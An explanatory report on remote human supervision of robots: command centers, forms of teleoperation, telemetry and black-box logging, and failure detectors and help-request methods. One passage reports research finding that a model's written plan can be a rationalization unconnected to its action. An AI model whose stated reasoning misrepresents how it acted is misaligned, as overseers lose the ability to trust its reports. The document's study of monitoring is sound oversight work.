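# Remote human supervision of robots in homes, schools and hospitals

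## What remote supervision of robots is

In remote supervision, a person in another place, called the remote operator, watches a working robot, answers its requests for help or takes control of its movements. Hospitals, hotels and households use it with mobile robots, and driverless car companies use it on public roads. Robots in busy buildings need a remote operator because they keep encountering situations that their software cannot handle, and writing software for each one would often cost more than paying people to deal with them.

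### A bed across the corridor

Aethon, a company in Pittsburgh, makes the TUG, a wheeled robot that hauls medicines, meals, linen and rubbish through hospitals. It navigates with sonar, infrared sensors and a laser scanner, using a map of the building that Aethon prepares beforehand. In the mid-2010s, the company's marketing chief, Tony Melanson, told a trade journalist what happens when a bed blocks a hallway and the robot cannot get around it (Aethon, *TUG autonomous mobile robot is mentioned in RIA article*). An algorithm detects the problem, and a signal goes over Wi-Fi and the internet to a command center in Pittsburgh, staffed day and night by technicians. A technician first tries to solve the problem remotely. If that fails, the technician sends a hospital employee to move the bed or the robot.

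Aethon had more than 450 robots in the field at the time, and according to Melanson, the command center resolved over 97 percent of their alerts without help from hospital staff. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how often the robots sent alerts. Melanson said Aethon used a command center because building every recovery into the robot "would just become too expensive and too complicated". Aethon still advertises the service in *It's more than a delivery robot*, where it promises a command center that monitors the robots around the clock and steps in when necessary.

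Fraunhofer IML, a German logistics research institute, developed a hospital robot called RemRob and piloted it in Münster until November 2023. According to the institute's *A Game-Changer for Hospital Logistics*, a robot that cannot pass an obstacle sends an error report to a control station. An operator there puts on smart glasses that show the robot's surroundings in three dimensions and drives it past the obstacle. The robot then finishes the delivery alone.

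### Edge cases

Melanson called such problems edge cases. An edge case is a situation that the robot's software can't handle reliably because it wasn't adequately prepared for it. A bed in a hospital corridor can be an edge case for a robot even though nurses see one often. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of driverless cars for about thirty years, takes the same view of those cars in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. His definition covers anything that the training data lack or under-represent, however ordinary it looks to a bystander.

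The field has no agreed definition of "edge case". *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a proposal to use the term only for a single condition at its extreme, such as very poor visibility, and to use "corner case" for a combination of ordinary conditions, such as moderate rain on a bend in dense traffic. Most writers use the two terms interchangeably. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reports a more practical definition of "rare", which covers situations that the designers did not document but that occur often enough across a full fleet to be a problem.

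Events that are each very rare can still cause regular trouble if there are many kinds of them. Koopman (2018) illustrated this with an invented example in which a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each occurs once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would show each kind about ten times, and engineers could, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once per 100 billion miles, and the same testing would reveal only about 1,000 of them, or 1 percent. Fixing all of those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. Statisticians call this second pattern a heavy tail. Nobody has counted the kinds of surprise in a hospital corridor, and the example does not prove that robots face a heavy tail, but it shows why a long and successful trial is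 weak evidence that they do not.

Many edge cases involve only familiar objects. Koopman's example is a stop sign with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole stands in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole up, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes people, poles and signs, but only the relation between them distinguishes the two scenes. A delivery robot would face a similar problem in telling an empty bed against a wall from a bed that two porters are about to push.

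### Why a learned policy can fail without an alarm

A growing number of robots act on a learned policy, a program that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing it rule by rule. Many times a second, it takes in data such as a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs the next movement. It does this even when the input resembles nothing in its training. Koopman pictures the training data as clusters of points, one for dry roads and one for wet. A damp road falls between them, and the system may treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A flooded road falls far outside both, and the system has no basis for any response. In such cases, a machine-learning system's estimate of its own reliability also tends to stay high when it should drop.

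The TUG's trouble with the bed is milder by comparison, because software that searches a map and finds no route can report the failure. A policy that clears tables might close its gripper on empty air, move to the sink anyway and start on the next cup without ever producing an error message. Koopman writes about cars, and how far his observation applies to household and hospital robots depends on the policy and on any checks engineers have added.

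### The forms of supervision

Forms of human help differ in who decides what the robot should do, who moves it, and who must react if a child steps into its path. The table lists them from the most continuous remote involvement to the least, followed by in-person help.

| Form | Who decides | Who moves the robot | Who must react in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | The operator | The operator, through continuous commands | The operator |
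| Shared control | The operator, within limits that software sets | Both at once | Software for the hazards it can detect, the operator for the rest |
| Remote assistance | The operator on the point in question, software on everything else | Software | Software |
| Monitoring | Software | Software | Software first, then the watcher, if the watcher has a way to stop the robot |
| Help on site | The person present, sometimes on a remote operator's request | That person by hand, or software once the way is clear | The person present, for anything the robot's own safeguards miss |

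Direct teleoperation needs the most reliable and responsive connection between operator and robot. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the automotive version, in which a mobile network carries sensor data to the operator and steering, throttle and brake commands back to the vehicle. Safety then depends heavily on delay, network stability and how much of the scene the operator can take in from a screen.

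In shared control, the person steers while software balances, steadies or restrains the machine. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the usual pattern for assistive robots: the user gives coarse guidance, software refines it into exact motions, and an arbitration rule determines whose input prevails at each moment. Some systems for cars use a simpler rule, executing the operator's command if it looks safe and overriding it if a collision seems imminent. Many humanoid robots instead divide control by body part. According to *GAE* (2026), the person commands the arms or torso and a separate policy handles walking, which makes crouching or kicking difficult because those movements need the whole body. *SAPS* (2026) blends an operator's commands with the output of a vision-language-action model, a policy that works from camera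 images and a written instruction. It also cites a study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred to keep control themselves even if performance suffered.

Remote assistance covers a range of smaller interventions. Majstorović and colleagues list three for cars, and each would also suit the robot in front of the hospital bed. The operator can click a few waypoints on a camera image, and the vehicle plans its own motion along them. The software can compute several paths and let the operator pick one. Or the operator can correct the machine's perception by outlining a supposed obstacle and marking the area as free. Trajectory guidance is harder to classify, because the operator draws the exact path and sets the speed, and the vehicle only follows. The survey classes it as remote driving, since the vehicle no longer avoids hazards on its own.

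The British Standards Institution makes a similar distinction. BSI (2023) defines remote assistance as excluding driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention, whereas a remote driver drives in real time and can overrule the automated system. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the company's robotaxi staff as assistants who answer requests, do not watch cars continuously, and give advice that the car's software may reject. Koopman argues that safety can still depend on this advice. Although the software must react in time, it may be acting on what the assistant told it. If it cannot tell whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly answers that it is green, the software has no better information with which to catch the mistake.

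A person monitoring a robot has even less to do, and often less power over it. For cars, Majstorović and colleagues mention little that this person can do beyond triggering an emergency stop or a safe fallback, the state a robot goes into when it can neither continue nor get help.

Help from staff on site is easy to overlook because it doesn't come from a control room. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) notes that a robot that travels by itself may still need staff to load it, confirm receipt, sort out access problems and rescue a failed delivery. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated robot deliveries using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital and assumed values for handling times. When the dispatch software chose robot missions to keep deliveries punctual, 46 percent of those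 missions began while every porter was busy, compared with 18 percent when it assigned robots at random. A nurse in Washington state told Proof News, in *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, that Moxi, a delivery robot with one arm, got lost so often that it eventually needed a handler to walk with it. Its maker replied that these early deployments had helped to refine how the robot uses elevators.

### Approving and watching

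A remote operator may have to approve a robot's action before it starts, or may watch and interrupt if necessary. Suppose a robot delivering medicines plans to squeeze past the foot of a bed. If the robot needs approval, it waits, and the medicines arrive late if the operator is busy with another robot. If the operator is only watching, the robot sets off at once and the operator has a few seconds to stop it. An operator who is busy during those seconds may miss the chance to prevent an accident.

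Barshi, writing about aviation, separates people "in the loop", who control a machine directly, from people "on the loop", who supervise automation and must be ready to step in when it fails. An approver fits neither description well, because they can veto what the robot proposes but can't control it directly. A policy issues several commands a second, too many for a person to approve one by one, so in practice the person approves a plan. Software or a watcher must then deal with anything that goes wrong while the robot carries out the plan.

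### Why product labels mislead

One service may use most of these forms within an hour. *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Cognicept, a Singapore company. Around 2019, its 14 remote operators looked after robots that included 60 hotel delivery robots made by Savioke. When an alert came in, an operator looked through the robot's cameras. The operator could steer the robot clear of an obstacle or, if it had lost track of its position, reset its location and let it drive on. Once, after a run of strange error codes, the operator saw on video a drunken wedding guest showing the robot to friends in a hotel room, and had to tell the hotel staff where to collect it.

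"Autonomous" and "teleoperated" are poor names for a product of this kind. The article about the TUG calls it "fully autonomous" shortly before describing the command center. Starship, which runs delivery robots on streets, told Communications of the ACM that its robots drive "99% autonomously", without specifying whether that meant miles, minutes or trips. Even a formal classification can depend on how a person helps. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes a hypothetical driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. A person in the operations center can drive it past with a joystick or send instructions that the car carries out itself. According to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the car is Level 3 on SAE's scale of driving automation if the person drives it and Level 4 if it follows instructions, though the obstacle and the maneuver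 are the same.

### Three purposes

Companies pay for remote help to finish tasks, prevent harm and collect training data. The TUG's command center mainly helps the robot finish its task. Preventing harm is the main purpose where a mistake can injure someone, and Koopman considers remote assistants an essential part of a robotaxi's safety. Training data is meant to improve later robots. Fraunhofer IML stores the exchanges between operator and robot so that the robot will need less help over time, and *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) calls remote operation of that household robot "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline".

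These purposes can conflict. An operator who stops a robot prevents harm but leaves the delivery undone. A porter who rolls the bed aside gets the medicines to the ward quickly, but the robot's log contains no example of how to get past a bed. It also matters who owns the records. Helen Greiner, a cofounder of the robot maker iRobot, warned in Communications of the ACM that a company that hires outsiders to rescue its robots loses direct knowledge of when they need help and the chance to learn from it.

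## What a remote supervisor can see

A remote operator knows about a robot only what its data show, and most of those data never leave the robot. Its cameras may have a clear view of a bed in the corridor while the operator sees only an error code and a dot on a floor plan. Some information is lost at each stage of recording, selection and transmission between the sensors and the operator's screen.

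### From the sensors to the screen

A robot's sensors capture only part of its surroundings. A forward camera captures nothing behind the robot, and a laser scanner mounted near the floor detects only the four wheels of a bed. The sensors still produce a lot of data. *Boxi* (2025) describes a sensor package for research robots that records about 25 GB in ten minutes. Nearly all of this is images and laser scans, while motion sensors and status messages make up on the order of 100 MB.

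The next stage is recording on the robot. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of 56 Toyota robots at eight sites, which people drove from remote centers for more than 80,000 hours to collect training data. The operators watched live sensor feeds, but each robot saved its recordings to an attached drive because wireless streaming lost frames whenever network delay fluctuated. The recording can therefore be more complete than what the operator saw. Compressing the images cut storage about tenfold with no visible loss of quality.

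Software then uploaded the recordings, retrying failed transfers, and aligned all the data streams to ten time steps per second. If a sensor had no new reading at a given step, the software repeated the old value and marked it as a repeat. Quality checks removed damaged or oddly long episodes. Of the roughly four million episodes in the training set, only 2,484, or 0.06 percent, carried a failure label. That small share may be suitable for training, but an engineer studying how these robots fail would have to go back to the raw recordings.

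Marking repeated values helps a remote supervisor distinguish a robot that is standing still from one that has stopped sending data. Smitterberg and Chen (2026), in *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree Go1*, examined 51 recordings from a four-legged robot. Their original logger wrote a row every two milliseconds, but the robot sent new data only about 50 times a second, so 90.3 percent of the rows repeated the row before. Two recordings contained stalls of 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. During such a stall, a dashboard using this log would show the robot standing still even if it was walking into a wall. The log also gave no way to tell a network fault from a stalled robot. The current version counts received, corrupted and lost packets, which makes missing data visible.

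A robot may keep moving when its connection drops. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), the hospital robot Moxi runs all its safety and autonomy functions on board, so it can finish a task without Wi-Fi, and it can fall back on a cellular network in dead zones. This is safer than relying on the network to avoid people, but a supervisor can lose sight of the robot while it is still driving along a ward.

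As data arrive, software checks them against rules called event triggers. A trigger might fire when a robot has stood still for thirty seconds in the middle of a delivery, or when its bumper registers contact. It marks the moment for upload and raises an alert if someone needs to act at once. The live dashboard usually shows only a status, a position and perhaps one camera view, much less than the robot records. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a dataset of working records, shows what the underlying log can include, such as the robot's state, speed and diagnostic messages, and time-stamped events from the dispatch software. These fields can show when a job changed, but not what blocked the robot.

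### Which signals reveal which failures

No single signal is enough to diagnose a problem. The table lists the signals most worth sending, with the problem each can reveal and the question it leaves unanswered.

| Signal | Trouble it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Battery level | A robot that will not finish its round, or a battery that drains faster than it used to | Whether the battery is old or a wheel is dragging |
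| Motor load | A jammed wheel, contact with an obstacle, a gripper that holds nothing | Whether the obstacle is a bed or a person |
| Position confidence | A robot that has lost its place after someone pushed it or moved the furniture | A robot that is sure of the wrong place |
| Task stage | A step that takes too long or starts out of order | Whether the previous step succeeded |
| Video | What blocks the way, and who is nearby | Weight, grip force and anything outside the frame |
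| Planned action | A bad movement before it happens | Why the software chose it |
| Software version | A fault that appears across the fleet after an update | A fault in one robot's hardware |
| Age of the newest data | A frozen picture or a lost connection | Whether the robot or the network failed |

Signals are more useful in combination. For example, a table-clearing robot may head for the sink with an empty gripper while its task stage reads "carrying cup". If the camera can't see into the gripper, the operator's only sign of trouble is that the load on the gripper's motor is too low for a robot carrying a cup.

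Seeing the planned action gives an operator more warning with some robots than with others. A delivery robot that plans a route can show the operator its path through the whole corridor. A learned policy often commits to only about a second of movement at a time, so seeing its next movements gives the operator very little warning.

### The cost of sending everything

Video accounts for most of the data a robot sends. Suppose a robot has three cameras, each producing a compressed stream of 4 megabits per second. Together they produce 12 megabits (1.5 megabytes) per second, or 5.4 GB per hour. Over an eight-hour day, one robot produces 43.2 GB and 100 robots produce about 4.3 TB. If all 100 streamed at once from the same site, the site's outgoing connection would have to carry 1.2 gigabits per second.

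Records without images are much smaller than video. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, estimates that a detailed log of a robot's decisions, written ten times a second, would take 70 to 175 MB per hour, or 1 to 3 percent of the size of the video. A large fleet would still produce a lot of data, so Temel proposes keeping everything for 24 hours, then keeping only flagged decisions in full and summarizing the rest.

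Fleets have the same reason to upload selected events instead of continuous video, but an event trigger catches only what its author thought of. *Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse aisle partly blocked by clutter. Every robot steers around the clutter and loses a little time, but none fails or asks for help. Days later, an operator notices that tasks took longer than usual and has no images to show why. A gripper that closes on empty air can go unrecorded in the same way.

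Selection also distorts rates. If a hospital fleet keeps footage only of beds that blocked a robot, engineers cannot count the beds that robots passed without trouble, so they cannot tell whether beds are hard to pass or just common. Uploading a random 1 percent of ordinary operation would add about 43 GB a day in the example above and give engineers normal footage to compare with the failures.

Yammine and colleagues propose regular sampling. A computer on each robot turns a three-second clip into compact numerical summaries, which a server can later use to answer questions about the scene or rebuild a close approximation of the picture. They calculate that 100 robots processing one clip every 12 seconds would upload about 132 GB in an eight-hour day, about 3 percent of the video total. This schedule leaves nine of every 12 seconds unrecorded, so a two-second event would fall entirely within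 a gap about 58 percent of the time. Sampling much more often would need faster hardware, because the slowest encoding program takes 11.8 seconds per clip on the robot's computer.

The summaries can also mislead. Yammine and colleagues use them to color a live map that shows which aisles are occupied. On 914 frames from a simulated warehouse, the classification behind the map correctly identified 73.8 percent of the occupied scenes and 68.7 percent of the clear ones. A supervisor who relied only on the colors would miss about a quarter of the obstructions and see many that were not there.

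### Two meanings of observability

In control theory, a system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from the commands it received and its outputs over some period. For example, the state of a robot rolling down a corridor at constant speed consists of its position *p* and its speed *v*. If the robot reports its position twice, a time Δt apart, the engineer can calculate *v* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/Δt and so knows the whole state. If it reports only its speed, the engineer can't work out where it started from any number of readings, so its position is not observable. Adding a sensor that detects one marker on the wall would make its position observable.

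People who run robot fleets use "observability" more loosely, to mean how well they can tell from the data what a robot is doing and why. A learned policy may not be observable in either this sense or the stricter one.

The closest thing many such policies have to an internal state is their activations, the numbers the network computes to turn a camera image into a movement. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models including OpenVLA. A single layer of OpenVLA produces 4,096 activations for every small piece of its input, while each action consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each. Many sets of activations lead to the same action, so nobody can recover the activations by watching the arm.

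Engineers can also obtain the activations by rerunning the policy, if the robot saved the exact images, the instruction, the software version and any random numbers that the policy used. But this gives them many thousands of unlabeled numbers, which don't explain why the robot acted as it did. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that closes its gripper short of a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy located the bowl incorrectly or triggered the gripper too early.

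### Looking for reasons inside a policy

Ahmed and colleagues try to interpret a robot policy's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each nonzero entry tends to track one thing, and the method gives it a name such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the system reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. To test the names, the researchers forced individual entries to a high value in simulation. In OpenVLA, the arm moved as the name predicted for 12 of 14 motion concepts.

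The explanations were much less reliable than this test might suggest. They gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 simulated OpenVLA failures. On a physical robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, they were right for 3 of the 8 failures the researchers could score. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limited set of task phases that their named concepts cover.

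Jin and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of the robot policy OpenVLA with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which captured 99.8 percent of the variation in those activations. The robot's success rate in simulation fell from 68 percent to 0.2 percent, so the reconstruction had left out something the policy needed. In another policy, π0.5, the same kind of replacement left success at 95 percent or more at every layer they tested. A diagnostic tool that works on one policy may therefore need new checks before anyone relies on it for another.

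Some policies write out a plan in words before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) warn against logging that text as the reason for the action. They compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes and found that further training often brought the planned path closer to an expert's even when the written reasoning had not improved or had become worse. Text that agrees with the action can still be a rationalization, because the network may have computed the action without using the text.

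*Do What You Say* (2025) identifies a separate problem, in which the robot's plan is sound but its movements fail to carry it out. A record of the instruction also does not prove that the instruction had any effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that how much a robot's actions change when an instruction is reworded varies by model.

Temel would instead build the explanation into the robot's software, which would log every decision with the sensor evidence, the alternatives and the reason. In one simulated encounter, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 meters away, and the log records that it would have slowed down rather than stopped if the worker had been at least 2 meters away. Temel reports that 98.1 percent of 500 simulated decisions could be reconstructed, but the paper also counts 23 incomplete records, which would imply 95.4 percent.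 Both figures measure whether the log contains an action, alternatives and a reason, not whether the reason is true. The format suits software that compares options before acting, but not a policy that turns an image directly into a movement, which has no rejected options to log.

### Reconstructing an incident

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine an elderly woman who lives with an assistance robot. A neighbor sees her lying on the floor, and paramedics find the robot wandering about. It should have called for help but did not. Investigators would want to know what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The family would depend for answers on the manufacturer, which might not have the records.

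In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed a remedy, the "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the idea and notes that researchers still had to settle what to record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. Researchers then built trial versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

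Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned this experience into a draft standard and invited comments. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot. When the recorder's memory is full, it overwrites the oldest record. The standard includes fields for the command sent to each motor and the motor's actual movement, for sensors, battery, Wi-Fi and camera images, and for the robot's decision, with an optional reason.

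The draft is a modest starting point. Everything in a record of the robot's operation is optional, including the decision, except times and housekeeping fields. The draft suggests recording sensor data every two seconds and a camera image every ten by default. A hospital robot moving at one meter per second would travel two meters between sensor records and ten between images, so the log could easily miss a collision with a bed. If a recorder with room for 1,800 sensor records overwrites the oldest ones, it keeps only the last hour at that rate, so a robot that keeps moving around for an afternoon after its owner falls would lose its record of the fall.

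A pre-event buffer reduces both problems. The robot holds the last minute or so of detailed data in memory, and a trigger copies it to permanent storage along with what follows. At the rates used above, one minute from three cameras takes 90 MB. The buffer must cover the time before the trigger because the cause usually comes first. Recording should also continue after the trigger. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, and only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in those attempts showed the failure.

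Investigators also need clocks that agree. Suppose a robot logs a collision at 14:03:10.0 and the operator's workstation logs a stop command at 14:03:09.0. The operator seems to have reacted in time, but if the workstation's clock is 1.5 seconds behind the robot's, the command came half a second after the collision. The draft standard requires each record to include both the recorder's time and the robot's own time, so an investigator can correct for a difference between those two, but an operator's workstation adds a third clock. Even the draft's sample log contains a timing error. A "Run" command has the same timestamp as an earlier "Halt", although it appears among records made about eleven seconds later. Timestamps can also mark the wrong moment. Smitterberg and Chen point out that the Go1 logger stamps data when they reach the laptop, not when the robot produces them.

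For a remotely supervised robot, the log must also show who was in control. The draft has a field for text commands but no dedicated fields for the remote operator's identity or for whether a person or the software was steering, so a manufacturer would have to add these in the space left for custom data. Manufacturers could follow the driverless vehicle company Aurora, which links the recording of each remote session to the specialist's user ID, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A useful record would include the time of each handover, every command and the images as they appeared on the operator's screen, which may have been older or of lower quality than those on the robot.

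A log entry that reads only "operator intervened" would not be enough. *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes this point about software agents. A log may record that a program queried a database but omit the query, so nobody can reconstruct the action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need a model's complete inputs, but that the value of keeping them must be weighed against storage costs and privacy. For a robot on a hospital ward, those inputs include pictures of patients.

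Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a black box in staged accidents. Volunteers played warehouse workers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton. The wearer scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, the wearer was hurt while lifting a box. Two other volunteers, who had not seen these events, investigated using interviews and a log of 12 values per second. Every value dropped to zero at the time of the second accident, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They could not determine whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had kept the muscle sensors' data from being recorded. Their recommendations included an alarm to warn the wearer when those sensors fail.

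## How a robot decides to ask for help

Researchers call remote supervision human-gated if an operator watches the robot on a screen and decides when to step in, and robot-gated if the robot's software decides when to ask for help. Human-gated supervision requires the operator's attention throughout every task, even when nothing goes wrong. Robot-gated supervision frees the operator for other work but relies on the software to detect failures. If a table-clearing robot closes its gripper on empty air and the software doesn't detect the mistake, the operator receives no request and doesn't know to check.

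### Watching compared with waiting for requests

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had ten people supervise three simulated robots that each had to thread a ring onto a post. When participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to take over, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. When the robots requested help using the researchers' own method, they completed 9.2, and the participants found 33 matching pairs in a card game between requests.

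Badly chosen requests for help led to worse results than having the operator watch the robots. With an older method, which interrupted participants about 22 times per session compared with 8 for the new one, the robots completed only 3.0 tasks. The study defines the burden on the supervisor as *B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*), where *C* is the number of interventions, *L* is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and *I* is the time spent helping. If switching takes 20 seconds and helping takes 10, eight requests take 4 minutes of the operator's time and 22 take 11 minutes, most of it lost in switching.

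### Asking before acting

Some requests concern what a person wants, before anything has gone wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a kitchen robot that is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, uses a large language model to plan, and works in four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
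2. The software asks the model to pick one and records the probability it assigns to each option.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns confidence estimates of unknown reliability into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The researchers labeled 400 example scenarios with the correct option. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that option, so a high score means the model did badly. For a target of 85 percent, the basic method sorts the 400 scores and takes the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.90, the cutoff is 0.10. If the model then gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl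 0.40, both stay in the set, so the robot asks for help.

The method works because a new scenario drawn in the same way as the 400 is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. Its score is therefore no higher than the 341st at least 85 percent of the time, and in those cases the correct option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. In one set of kitchen scenarios, the robot needed help 67 percent of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86 percent with OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5.

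The guarantee requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so calibrating in one family's kitchen provides no guarantee in another's. It also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the physical kitchen test, the plan was right in 87 percent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76 percent. Without help, it completed the task in 51 percent. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and the language models date from 2023, so these help rates are weak evidence of how often a current household robot would need to ask.

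### Detecting trouble during a task

A failure detector is a program that runs alongside the policy to detect problems that KnowNo would miss, such as a cup slipping out of the gripper after the robot has chosen its plan. It computes a score from what is happening and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot can then stop and send a help request. The table lists the main kinds of detector.

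| Detector | Input | Score | Basis of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | Current sensor readings, fed to several policies | How much their proposed movements differ | Situations the robot has met before |
| Unfamiliar observation | Current camera images and joint positions | How unlike successful runs they are | Scores from successful runs |
| Inconsistent actions | Successive plans from one policy | How much the plans conflict where they overlap | Scores from successful runs |
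| Lack of progress | Video so far, task description and elapsed time | A vision-language model's verdict, "ok" or "failure" | None, because the verdict is already yes or no |
| Internal probe | The policy's activations | Estimated likelihood of failure | Scores from successful runs |

In ThriftyDAgger, the method used in the ring-threading study, the robot asks for help if either of two scores is too high. The first score measures how unfamiliar the situation is. Engineers train several policies on different random samples of the same human demonstrations. The policies produce similar movements in familiar situations but tend to diverge in unfamiliar ones, so the software averages the variance of their outputs across the parts of the movement. The second score measures risk, because a familiar situation can still be difficult, for example when the ring is wedged against the post. It equals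 1 minus the estimated chance of finishing the task.

The software sets the thresholds from a budget for how often the robot may ask for help. If the supervisor is willing to receive requests at 1 percent of time steps, the software sets each threshold at the level that only 1 percent of the robot's past situations exceeded. In the simulated test, disagreement triggered requests at 1.15 percent of steps and risk at 0.79 percent, which together was nearly twice the budget. The budget doesn't limit how long each intervention lasts or how many failures go undetected. After Hoque and colleagues trained the policy on the corrections it received, it succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts in which it could ask for help. With help available, a version trained and run without the risk score succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and one without the disagreement score succeeded in 12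 of 20.

A detector for unfamiliar observations needs no examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such detector, FAIL-Detect. Its most consistent score comes from a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into random noise centered on zero. The network tends to place unfamiliar observations far from zero, and the score is the squared distance from zero. At each moment in the task, the threshold is the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin set by conformal prediction.

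Researchers tested several scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks and on a physical two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The best score in simulation had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 percent, and the best on the physical robot had an average of about 74 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50 percent.

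A robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar scene. The spill-cleaning robot had trained with white and gray towels, and the researchers gave it a green one. In new physical settings like this, a detector with thresholds calibrated under the usual conditions sometimes flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating helped, but it required successful runs in each new setting. A hospital that changed its bed linen might face the same problem.

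Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, looked instead for conflicts between a robot's successive plans. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the one before. Their system, Sentinel, samples many possible plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts. It needs many samples because a policy may have two good ways around an obstacle, and a single plan to go left would seem to conflict with a single plan to go right. Sentinel adds up the distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95 percent of successful runs stayed below.

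Sentinel's consistency score catches erratic movement but often misses a robot that moves steadily toward the wrong result. Sentinel therefore also sends a vision-language model the video recorded so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is making progress. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of video, it classified every run as a failure. In simulated tests where most failures involved steady movement toward the wrong result, the consistency score alone caught 44 percent of failures and the combined system caught 93 percent. On a physical robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes.

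A probe is a small network that computes a failure score from a policy's internal activations. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one on the activations in a policy's last layer, using successful and failed runs labeled only by how they ended. One probe covers many tasks, so the researchers tested it on tasks left out of its training. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random success. Guessing gives 50 percent. Across four simulated combinations of policy and test set, the better version of SAFE averaged 78 percent on unseen tasks, and the best alternative averaged 74. The probe adds less than a millisecond to each decision, while Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for Sentinel's consistency score with 256 sampled plans.

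In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues built an alarm from the named entries of their sparse autoencoder, such as "gripper near the bowl". The software computes a score from how active each entry has been over short, medium and long periods, so the score can also rise when an entry that should have become active has not. The alarm sounds only if the score stays above the threshold for three frames, so a single noisy frame cannot trigger it. The alert could include a suggested reason for the operator, but the method's explanations of failures were often wrong.

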